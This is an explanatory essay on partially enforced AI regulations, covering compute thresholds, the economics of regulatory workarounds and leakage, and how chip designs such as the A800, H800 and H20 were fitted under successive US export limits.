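# Partially Enforced AI Rules: How They Are Worked Around, What They Cost, and How to Tell in Advance Whether One Will Protect

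## How an AI rule is supposed to reach a risk

AI rules are laws and regulations meant to make particular harms from artificial intelligence less likely. Some deal with national security, such as the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Others deal with everyday unfairness, such as New York City's requirement that employers have their hiring software tested for bias. Because it is usually too late to act once the harm has happened, most of these rules have officials check something earlier and easier to see, such as a shipment or a test report, and rely on its connection to the harm. If that connection is weak, a rule can restrict the companies that obey it while the people it was meant to stop continue by other means. Such a rule is partially enforced, even if the officials are diligent.

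### The chain from chips to harm

Most of the harms people fear from advanced AI come at the end of the same chain. It starts with chips, specialised processors that do arithmetic very fast, which a company installs by the thousand in a data centre. A developer uses them for a training run, in which the chips process text and other data for weeks or months and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. The finished model is a file of those weights. The developer releases it by letting customers query it over the internet or by publishing the file for anyone to download. People use the model to write code or rank job applicants, and some of those uses end in harm.

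The chain is not always this simple. A developer can use a model in-house without releasing it. Chips are also needed both to train a model and to run it. A single request to a finished model takes far less computation than training did, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, points out that a widely used model can in time consume several orders of magnitude more computation than its training. So a limit on chips affects both how good a model a country can build and how many people it can serve.

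Each link offers officials something different to check.

| Link | What officials can check | A rule that works there |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Who is buying, and where the chips are going | US export controls |
| Data centre | Who is renting the computing power | US remote-access rule of November 2026 |
| Training run | How much computation it took | The EU AI Act's threshold for general-purpose models |
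| Finished model | What risks the developer has found in it | The AI Act's risk-assessment duties for models above that threshold |
| Release | What the developer discloses | California's SB 53 |
| Use | What job the system does, and how fairly | The AI Act's bans and high-risk rules; New York City's Local Law 144 |
| Harm | What went wrong | Incident reporting under SB 53 and the AI Act |

The AI Act appears four times because a statute can contain several rules. But each duty is checked at only one link, and that check doesn't cover what happens at the other links.

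### Four sets of rules and where they stand

The US chip controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has expanded since October 2022, require a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China and a number of other countries. On 19 November 2026, BIS extended them to chips for data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The extension is an interim final rule, so it is already in force, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

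The EU's AI Act, published in 2024 and amended in 2026, bans some uses of AI, puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and gives CV-sorting software and exam scoring as examples of high-risk uses. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025 and the general-purpose duties that August. The ninth ban, added by the 2026 amendment, covers AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and took effect on 2 December 2026. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated by its research service in October 2026), they start in December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the bodies writing the technical standards missed their deadlines.

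California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, leaves developers of the most powerful models to design their own risk management, requires them to disclose it, and gives state bodies a role in verifying their claims. The state is still deciding how to apply the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies it should cover among the open choices. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

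New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The law is in force, and the city agency that enforces it is under pressure to do so more strictly.

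### The vocabulary

A rule's *targeted risk* is the harm its makers want to make less likely or less severe. For the chip controls, that is roughly China's development of frontier AI with military and economic consequences for the United States. The *enforcement point* is the step in the chain where officials check compliance. For the original chip controls, that was the export of a chip.

Officials often cannot measure the risk itself, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure that a developer can estimate before training begins. A *trigger* is the condition that brings a firm, model or transaction under a rule, such as crossing 10²⁵ operations. A trigger need not involve a number. For example, an employer comes under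 Local Law 144 by using an automated hiring tool, regardless of how much computing power the tool needs.

Governments also give some companies, such as chip sellers and cloud providers, a legal duty to screen others. These *gatekeepers* may, for instance, have to establish who a customer is before renting out a large cluster of chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers such identity checks straightforward for one provider acting alone. Coordinating them across providers is hard, because a customer whom one provider turns away can divide the work among several others.

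A *workaround* is any way, legal or not, of keeping the regulated capability or activity without meeting the rule. For example, a company might have an employee sign off its AI system's recommendations and then argue that the law no longer covers the system. *Displacement* is the movement of a risky activity to a place, actor or method that the rule does not cover, as when a Chinese developer that cannot get enough chips at home trains its models in a data centre in another country. The two terms describe the same events, but displacement refers to where the risk goes rather than to what the firm does. The distinction matters because some workarounds are so expensive or clumsy that the risk is smaller after the move.

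### Counting computation

Rules near the top of the chain depend on measures of computation, and the units are easy to mix up.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). This unit is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which engineers use to rate chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the computation used to the distance a car has travelled; the chip's rating is then the car's speed. There is no agreed way to count training compute. Most estimates include only the final pre-training run, the long phase in which a model learns from broad data, whereas the AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

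US export controls measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. This puts chips that do many rough calculations on the same scale as chips that do fewer precise ones. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is a little under 16,000. Analysts still use the H100 as a yardstick, expressing computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply it. The November 2026 rule applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100-equivalents.

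Whether the American limit is stricter than the European one depends on how long the machines run, because the total number of operations is speed multiplied by time. For example, 760 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, complicates this chain. The developer puts many questions to the stronger model, which somebody else has released, and uses the answers as training data. The weaker model picks up some of the stronger one's ability with much less computation than it would take to develop that ability from scratch. Ansari lists distillation, together with fine-tuning and training spread across reporting boundaries, among the techniques that could defeat a compute threshold.

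### Avoidance, evasion and "avoision"

Evasion means breaking a rule, for example by shipping export-controlled chips to China under a false description. A chip designer who builds a processor just below the controlled speed is practicing avoidance, which means complying with a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Prosecutors can charge people with evasion, but stopping avoidance usually requires changing the rule or persuading a court to read it differently.

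Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use "avoision", a term from earlier legal scholarship, for conduct that falls between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. They catalogue a behaviour only if it complies with the letter of the AI Act, goes against its intent in some way, and makes economic sense for the firm. In one precedent they cite, the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, and seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to get crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified.

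On those criteria avoision is lawful by definition, and it seems to differ little from avoidance. The extra word is useful because a firm often cannot know, when it acts, whether it is avoiding a rule or evading it. Renting chips is a current example. The November 2026 rule makes assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster call those assertions "contestable". Depending on who is right, an operator that thought it was avoiding the controls may have been evading them.

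The criterion about intent is hard to apply too. The AI Act is meant to promote innovation as well as protect people, so a firm that moves its work into the Act's research exemption can plausibly say it is serving one of the law's purposes. Yew and colleagues also acknowledge that avoision under the Act has been little documented so far. Their catalogue is mainly a set of good forecasts, supported by analogies from other fields.

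### Three ways for a rule to fail

When critics say that an AI rule "isn't enforced", they may mean any of three things.

An AI rule may exist without anyone enforcing it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. In May 2025, under President Trump, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Most of the text nevertheless remained in the regulations until November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear during those eighteen months whether parts of the rule that restated older guidance were still valid.

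Or they may mean that the rule reaches some actors and misses others. Local Law 144 seems to be an example. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts that a New York State Comptroller audit in December 2025 judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. If an agency's own reviews miss violations, the employers that bear the cost of the law will mostly be those that would have complied without enforcement. This may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the agency has a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and staff, and a new data analysis division. Compute thresholds have a similar but less visible weakness. Ansari found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had an independent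 technical means of verifying the training compute that developers report, so a threshold constrains truthful developers more than untruthful ones.

The remaining possibility is that officials enforce the rule fully, but at the wrong link. Even if customs officers had intercepted every controlled chip on its way to China, a Chinese developer could still have rented identical chips in a third country and trained the same model over the network. BIS (2026) said the purpose of its November rule was to stop firms from circumventing existing restrictions through remote computing arrangements in third countries.

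A rough way to tell these conditions apart is to ask what a larger enforcement budget would do. More money would not have helped the Diffusion Rule, because the government did not want to apply it. More investigators would probably help with Local Law 144. If a rule is checked at the wrong link, more investigators would find no violations there, and the only remedy is to check somewhere else. A set of rules can also have more than one of these problems at once. Before November 2026, the chip controls missed some smugglers and did not clearly cover companies that rented computing power, so even an exact count of smuggled chips would have understated the computing power that Chinese developers could get.

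## Why a leaky rule can cost more than it protects

A rule that misses its main targets can do more harm than good, even if it restrains some companies. Those companies have to pay for compliance, and the ones that get around the rule may end up doing something riskier than before. Economists worked out how to weigh these effects long before anyone regulated AI, mostly by studying crime, power stations and cars.

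### When a firm works around a rule

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. If an offence brings an income Y, the chance of conviction is p and the fine is f, then its expected utility is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is the value the offender puts on a sum of money. For an offender who cares only about the average result, this comes down to Y − pf. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a $1,000 fine and a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which together amount to an expected punishment of $100.

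A company facing an AI rule can make the same comparison, with one more item. Workarounds cost money even if nobody is caught, because the company may need lawyers, a foreign subsidiary or slower chips. So it gains by working around the rule when

cost of the workaround + (chance of being caught × penalty) < cost of complying

Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 per cent to development costs. The Act's largest fines are €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue. A firm that saved €400,000 by ignoring the Act and risked a €35 million fine would come out ahead on average only if its chance of paying the fine were below about 1.1 per cent. Most breaches carry lower maximum fines, so the break-even chance is usually higher, but the fines are still large compared with the cost of complying.

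If the workaround is lawful, however, the firm faces no penalty and only has to compare the cost of the workaround with the cost of complying. Yew and colleagues expect the Act's heavy fines to push firms towards such workarounds.

A workaround can even benefit the developer who uses it. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter essay, compares compute thresholds with banking rules that get stricter as a bank grows. Banks generally want to grow, so staying small to avoid the rules is a sacrifice. But AI developers already want to use less computation because they have to pay for it, so a threshold rewards them for something they were trying to do anyway.

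Stigler argues that penalties also have to discourage people from moving on to something worse. A thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal $5,000. Similarly, a developer that faces ruin for filing a safety report late has little more to lose by concealing the model altogether. This is his objection to stopping evasion cheaply with very few investigators and enormous fines, which Becker's formula seems to allow because it considers only the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine.

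### What society gets for its money

The protection a rule provides depends on who complies with it:

risk reduction = (effect on those who comply × share of the risk they hold) − risk added by displacement

Suppose complying with a rule costs each of ten developers $5 million and halves the risk from their models. If all ten comply, society pays $50 million and the total risk falls by 50 per cent. But suppose two of the developers hold 80 per cent of the risk and find a workaround. The other eight still pay $40 million, but because they hold only 20 per cent of the risk, the total falls by just 10 per cent, a fifth of the reduction under full compliance.

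| Invented case | Compliance cost | Change in total risk | Cost per percentage point removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten comply | $50 million | −50% | $1 million |
| Two developers with 10% of the risk each work around the rule | $40 million | −40% | $1 million |
| Two developers with 80% of the risk between them work around it | $40 million | −10% | $4 million |
| The same two also become 10% riskier | $40 million | −2% | $20 million |
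| The same two become 20% riskier | $40 million | +6% | None removed |

Losing two ordinary developers doesn't reduce the rule's value for money. Problems arise when the developers that hold most of the risk are also best able to avoid the rule. If they then become more than 12.5 per cent riskier, the total risk is higher than with no rule. That could happen if, for example, they moved their training to a data centre that was easier to steal from.

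A rule can also reduce risk but cost more than that reduction is worth. If society values each percentage point of risk reduction at $2 million, full compliance brings $100 million of protection for $50 million. The leaky version brings $20 million of protection for $40 million, so having no rule would be better than having the leaky one. At $10 million a point, even the leaky version is well worth having.

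Compliance costs belong in this sum, according to Stigler, who complained that enforcement agencies tend to overlook the costs they impose on the people they regulate. The cost of the workarounds belongs there too. Each of the two developers that escape would be willing to spend almost $5 million on a lawful workaround, so the total bill could approach $50 million, the price of full compliance, for a fifth of the protection. (Fines are different. Becker treats a fine as a transfer, because other people receive what the offender pays.)

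If compliance instead cost only $500,000 per developer, the leaky rule would cost $4 million, or $400,000 per percentage point. That is better value than the original rule with everyone complying.

### Incomplete regulation: power stations and factories

Economists have often studied climate policies that cover only some polluters. California could limit carbon emissions from power stations inside the state, but constitutional law and other limits on its jurisdiction prevented it from regulating all the out-of-state plants that sell it electricity. Fowlie (2009), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, estimated the effect of this gap. She used data on the costs, capacity and emissions of generators in California and six nearby states to simulate which of them would run in each hour of 2004. She compared a carbon price for all the generators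 with one for Californian generators only.

Pricing carbon only in California makes electricity more expensive to produce there, so exempt plants in other states supply more. Fowlie found that this partial regulation achieved about one-third of the emissions reductions of complete regulation, at more than twice the cost per ton. In the 2007 working-paper version, Fowlie estimated that emissions fell by about 3 per cent, compared with 9 to 10 per cent under complete regulation. Extra emissions from the exempt plants cancelled out 62 to 65 per cent of the regulated plants' cuts.

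In her model, leakage gets worse as the carbon price rises, so making an incomplete rule stricter also pushes more of the activity outside it. Leakage also gets worse with competition. When Fowlie assumed that no generator was big enough to influence prices, leakage offset the whole reduction in emissions from a carbon price of $10 a ton. This is a bad sign for AI rules that depend on where computing happens, because customers can use computing power, like electricity, from far away and have little reason to care where it comes from.

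Fowlie's results are simulations. Economists have since measured what firms did, and they disagree about how much displacement there is. Bartram, Hou and Kim (2021), in *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, studied 2,806 industrial plants belonging to 511 listed companies, before and after California introduced its carbon market in 2013. Companies that had difficulty raising money cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33 per cent relative to plants elsewhere, which would have looked like a great success to an official who saw only California's figures. But these companies raised emissions at their plants in other states by 29 per cent relative to companies with no Californian plants, and their total emissions increased by as much as 21 per cent.

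Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, found no such effect in Europe. The EU's carbon market covers only about 5 per cent of global emissions, so firms have plenty of places to move production. They compared French manufacturers inside the system with similar firms outside it, and estimated that the system reduced the regulated firms' emissions by 14 to 16 per cent. The regulated firms invested in cleaner equipment. They didn't shrink, and they didn't import more inputs or more carbon-intensive ones. Studies of some other countries are less encouraging, and one study of German manufacturers found no reduction in emissions.

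The firms seem to have responded differently because they had different options. The companies that left California mostly moved production to similar plants they already owned and weren't fully using. The French firms could buy equipment that saved energy as well as carbon, and once they had paid for it they had less reason to leave. By analogy, an AI rule is likely to leak if developers have spare computing capacity elsewhere, and less likely to leak if compliance is a one-off expense that also improves the product.

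### Rules keyed to something firms can change

Firms can also stay where they are and change the product to suit the rule. Japan's fuel-economy targets get easier in steps as cars get heavier. If a car is slightly too light for the next step, its manufacturer can either improve the engine or add weight. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) calls a rule "attribute-based" if compliance depends on a secondary feature that is not the rule's target, such as weight in this case.

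They collected data on the new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,100 and 1,700 configurations a year, and sorted them by weight into 10-kilogram groups. There were more than twice as many cars at each step as in the groups around it. If manufacturers had ignored the steps, the numbers would have changed smoothly from one group to the next. When the government moved the steps in 2009, the clusters moved with them, so it is hard to believe that anything other than the steps caused them.

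Ito and Sallee estimated how many cars the rule had affected by fitting a smooth curve to the groups away from the steps and counting the excess at the steps. They concluded that manufacturers had made 10 per cent of vehicles heavier in response to the rule, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which the standards were supposed to prevent, and are more dangerous to other people in a crash. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate the loss from the added weight at $1 billion a year.

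In the risk formula's terms, these manufacturers caused displacement while complying with the rule. AI companies could do something similar under a limit on a chip's rated speed or a model's training compute, since engineers can adjust both. Regulators could look for the same clusters just below a limit. That would work better for products that exist in large numbers than for frontier training runs, which are so few that a cluster could easily be a coincidence.

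Even so, Ito and Sallee's simulations suggest that the weight-based standard was more efficient than a single target for all cars, which would be very expensive for makers of heavy ones. The best option was a single target with tradable credits, which manufacturers that beat the target could sell to those that missed it. The weight-based rule cost twice as much as that option, according to *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018), a University of Chicago account of the published results.

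### The case for a leaky rule

Almost every law is only partly enforced, and Becker thought governments were right to allow this. He argued that a society should permit the number of offences that minimises the total of the harm done, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them. Past some point, preventing one more offence costs more than the harm it would do. Stigler likewise described the aim of enforcement as the degree of compliance that a society "believes it can afford". So it is unfair to judge an AI rule against a perfectly enforced version of it, since no such version is available.

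Fowlie shows that partial coverage can be better than full coverage in a market where a few large firms hold back production to keep prices high. If the exempt firms are more efficient, the exemption shifts production towards them, and the saving in production costs may outweigh the harm from extra pollution. An AI rule that exempted efficient, low-risk developers might have a similar benefit. But this argument doesn't apply when firms are exempt because they have the best lawyers.

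Most of the case for leaky AI rules depends on benefits that the ten-developer example leaves out, such as delay. Suppose the compliance costs recur every year, and the two riskiest developers comply for a year while they arrange their workaround. Over five years, the average risk reduction is then 18 per cent rather than 10, and each percentage point costs about $2.3 million rather than $4 million. The delay is worth more if other people use that year to prepare, for instance by fixing software that a dangerous model could attack.

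Workarounds can also make the risky activity more expensive. If the two developers have to rent computing power abroad at a 25 per cent higher price, a fixed budget buys them 20 per cent less. If their risk falls in proportion, the total reduction rises from 10 per cent to 26 per cent. Displacement then adds to the reduction in the formula instead of subtracting from it. This holds only if the budget is fixed, and a rich company or a government may just pay the difference.

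A rule that stops only people who can't manage a workaround is still valuable if they account for much of the risk. Their share of the risk varies a great deal. Biased hiring is spread over many ordinary employers, most of whom would probably not set up an elaborate scheme to avoid an audit. The American chip controls, by contrast, are aimed at some of the best-funded AI developers in China. But the strongest firms aren't always the ones that leave. In California, companies short of money moved their emissions, while those with easy access to finance stayed and paid.

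A leaky rule may also give the government information about what is going on. Ito and Sallee could detect the extra weight only because the Japanese transport ministry had records of the cars on sale. Hyperdimensional opposes using compute thresholds to trigger regulation of models, but accepts that they could still be used for reporting requirements at the frontier. This argument is weakened by the fact that a register is least informative about developers that avoid registering, though a large developer's sudden disappearance from it is also informative.

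Finally, governments can tighten a weak rule later, often more quickly than they could create a new one. Europe's carbon market began in 2005 with a cap so loose that its first permits were essentially worthless by the end of 2007. Colmer and colleagues nevertheless estimate that regulated French manufacturers cut their emissions by 14 per cent in that first phase, and the EU has since made the system stricter. In the ten-developer example, two leaky years followed by three years of full compliance would bring an average reduction of 34 per cent, at a cost of about $1.35 million per percentage point. But that result depends on governments closing the gap. Companies that have invested in a workaround have a strong incentive to lobby against closing it, and politicians may feel they have already dealt with the problem.

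### What would settle the question

These arguments can all be right about different rules, so choosing between them for a particular rule takes measurement. Someone would have to find out how much of the targeted risk the complying firms accounted for beforehand, and how much compliance reduced it. Comparing these firms with similar firms outside the rule, as Colmer and colleagues did, helps separate the rule's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. The measurement also has to track firms that work around the rule across borders and subsidiaries. Otherwise, California's carbon market would have looked like a success even at companies whose total emissions rose. Cost figures should include compliance, workarounds and enforcement, and cover enough years to show how long the workarounds took and whether the government closed them.

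Agencies don't usually publish numbers like these. Stigler's example is the US Federal Trade Commission, which reported that in fiscal 1966 it had inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases to get furs and textiles labelled truthfully. These figures measure how much the agency did, but not whether shoppers were better off or whether it should have inspected half as many plants.

Analysts can do some of the work of predicting displacement before a rule starts. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* provides simple formulae for this, using facts about an industry that they usually already have. For European steel, the formulae give an estimated leakage of at least 25 to 30 per cent unless production becomes cleaner. Displacement is harder to assess for AI, because a ton of carbon does the same damage wherever it comes from, while nobody has a comparable unit for the risk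 of an AI-assisted cyberattack.

A rough estimate may still be enough. In the earlier example, eight developers comply at a cost of $40 million, each percentage point of risk is worth $2 million, and there is no displacement. The rule pays for itself if those eight hold at least 40 per cent of the risk. An official who believes they hold between 10 and 25 per cent can reject the rule without a better estimate.

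## Chips designed to fit under export limits

A chipmaker whose best chip exceeds an export limit has a reason to make a weaker version. If the limit is 100 and the chip scores 120, the company can sell a version that scores 99. It has no reason to go down to 80, since that chip would be harder to sell and no more legal. The redesign is usually cheap because the company can disable part of a chip it already makes, and the market it keeps may be worth billions of dollars a year.

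Officials use numerical limits because exporters can check them. Kendler (2022) told exporters in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the first US controls on AI chips depended on a chip's technical parameters, not on a definition of AI. This made the rule easy to follow, but Nvidia's engineers could also see exactly what to change in a chip to keep it under the limits.

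### Slower links: the A800 and H800

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip met two conditions. Its processing speed had to be at least 4,800 TPP, which a chip reaches with, for example, 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It also had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips. A designer could therefore avoid the licence requirement by lowering either figure below its threshold, and would naturally lower the one that mattered less to customers.

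Nvidia complied by reducing the speed of its chips' links rather than their processing power. Its A100 chip, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,000 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, fell under the controls. The A800 had the same processing power but 400-gigabyte links. Nvidia also cut the links of the faster H100 from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to make the H800. Export Compliance Daily describes both the A800 and the H800 as developed to comply with the controls. The H800's TPP was more than three times the rule's threshold, but because its links were slower, Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence.

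Slow links between chips delay training, because developers split a large run across thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, and a chip waiting for data does no useful work. But engineers can reduce the amount of data sent, or send it while the chips are busy with something else. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and published the methods it used to cope with the slower links. With the redesigned chip, Chinese developers spent more time on engineering and lost some efficiency, but they still got the processing power that the rule was meant to deny them.

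BIS came to a similar view within a year, reporting in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

### Less arithmetic: the H20

The October 2023 rule dropped the link condition. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for the Chinese market around that condition. Under the new rule, a processing performance of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a data-centre chip under export controls.

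BIS also anticipated that a customer who could not buy one large chip might buy several small ones that were equally powerful together. It therefore added a measure called performance density, a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. Small, efficient chips score highly on it. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92.

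BIS created a second band below these limits, in which a seller could notify the agency and wait 25 days instead of applying for a licence. A chip fell into this band if its TPP was at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fitted under the second band as well. Its TPP was about 2,370, just over 1 per cent below the 2,400 line. Its density was only about 2.9, because Nvidia used the H100's large piece of silicon, roughly 814 square millimetres, and disabled most of its arithmetic capacity. The unused silicon still counted towards the area, which lowered the density and helped the chip comply.

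An H20 had about 15 per cent of an H100's processing performance, so a developer needed nearly seven H20s to match one H100, and had to house and power them all. But the H20 kept the H100's full 900-gigabyte-per-second links to other chips, and its memory was faster.

### Why memory bandwidth mattered

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read data from the memory beside it. The 2022 rule explicitly excluded this traffic from its link limit, and the 2023 rule didn't limit it either. That was reasonable for training, since a chip can do a great deal of arithmetic on each piece of data it reads. Bandwidth matters more for running a finished language model, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each word, or part of a word, in the answer.

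To produce each word or word-part for a single user, a chip has to read all of a model's weights. If the model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, an H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, can produce at most about 48 words or word-parts a second. An H20 has a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can produce up to 57. The H100 is faster when serving many users together, because each reading of the weights is then used for all of them and arithmetic speed matters more.

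Running models was already a large use of computing power, and it grew further after developers introduced reasoning models in late 2024, because these models write out pages of working before they answer. Developers also train them by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the good attempts, so a chip that generates text quickly is useful for training too. Capping a chip's arithmetic speed was therefore becoming a less reliable way to limit what it could contribute to frontier AI.

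BIS began restricting high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, but only as a separate component, so Nvidia could keep selling H20s with the same kind of memory attached.

That ended in April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two, so it would have applied to a slightly altered H20 as well. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion, and some Chinese buyers turned to smugglers during the ban. The government had imposed the requirement by letter, which is much quicker than issuing a rule, and it could also reverse course quickly. In July, Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences after all.

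### The H200 and a limit on quantity

The government went much further in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing licences for China with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 but faster memory, and its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900. Officials appear to have set these limits to fit chips already on sale, whereas in earlier rounds Nvidia had designed its chips to fit the limits.

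| Chip | TPP | Links, GB/s | Memory, GB/s | Limit and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2,000 | 2022: TPP 4,800 and links 600; licence needed |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | 2,000 | 2022: free to sell; controlled from late 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | 2022: licence needed |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | 2022: free to sell; controlled from late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 | 2023: under both bands; licence needed from April 2025 |
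| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | 2026: TPP 21,000 and memory 6,500; case-by-case review |

*Chip figures are rounded and refer to the versions for large servers.*

The new policy's conditions would make another redesign difficult. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a company cannot design a new one with a TPP of 20,999 to fit under the limit. Exporters must explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the country.

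The 2026 policy also limits volume. All the earlier rules applied to each chip separately, so a buyer with enough money could make up for weak chips by ordering more. Now the total processing performance of a product shipped to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received since the product's launch. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China. Those would have the processing power of more than three million H20s, so the cap is generous, though it does restrict sales. It also rises as American sales do.

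### Did the compliant chips defeat the rules?

The case that officials intended companies to sell chips designed to fit under the limits rests on what officials said at the start. Kendler said that BIS had "scoped these measures narrowly" to disrupt commerce as little as possible. Officials who restrict only the most powerful chips would expect companies to sell the rest, and Nvidia did nothing unlawful. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also argued that keeping the company out of China mainly helps Chinese competitors such as Huawei.

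But in the same presentation Kendler said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, which a narrow rule was unlikely to achieve. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line in a way that let China do AI, she would restrict its export "the very next day". The H20 still remained on sale for more than a year.

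The argument is easier to settle chip by chip. The A800 and H800 defeated the 2022 rule as a restraint on training because they kept all the processing power, as BIS effectively admitted in its 2023 finding. The H20 is a better example of a limit working, because BIS wrote the 2023 parameters to control chips for training, and the H20 was a poor training chip for its size and price. It ran models well because of a feature the rule did not measure. That omission is hard to describe as either a loophole Nvidia created or something officials had decided to allow.

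### The same problem at the factory

Chinese companies can also design their own AI chips and have them made by a foundry, a factory that produces chips to other companies' designs. The export limits apply to chips made by the leading foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, because it uses American technology, but a customer's unreleased chip has no published specifications for TSMC to check. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. The foundry may also make only the bare pieces of silicon, known as dies. Another company then packages these with memory and other dies, and the finished product may exceed a limit that no single die did.

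From 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, which gave chip designers another threshold to stay under. The agency later acknowledged that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limits, and that a customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging company build it into a controlled product.

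The best-known failure involved a false account of who the customer was. US restrictions have kept Huawei from using TSMC freely since 2020. In October 2024, TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found that TSMC had made a key component of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C AI processors. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to BIS that a Chinese design firm, Sophgo, had ordered about $500 million in silicon wafers as if for its own products and diverted them to Huawei. By his account, Huawei obtained millions of dies this way in 2023 and 2024, and TSMC faces a possible $1 billion penalty. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. If the chairman is right, this was evasion, unlike Nvidia's redesigns, but it exploited a similar weakness because TSMC relied on a description that the customer controlled.

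The foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025 reversed the burden of proof. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip it makes with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a more advanced one, is a controlled data-centre chip. It can overcome the presumption if the US government has approved the chip's designer; BIS initially approved 33 companies. It can also do so if the foundry or an approved packaging company attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

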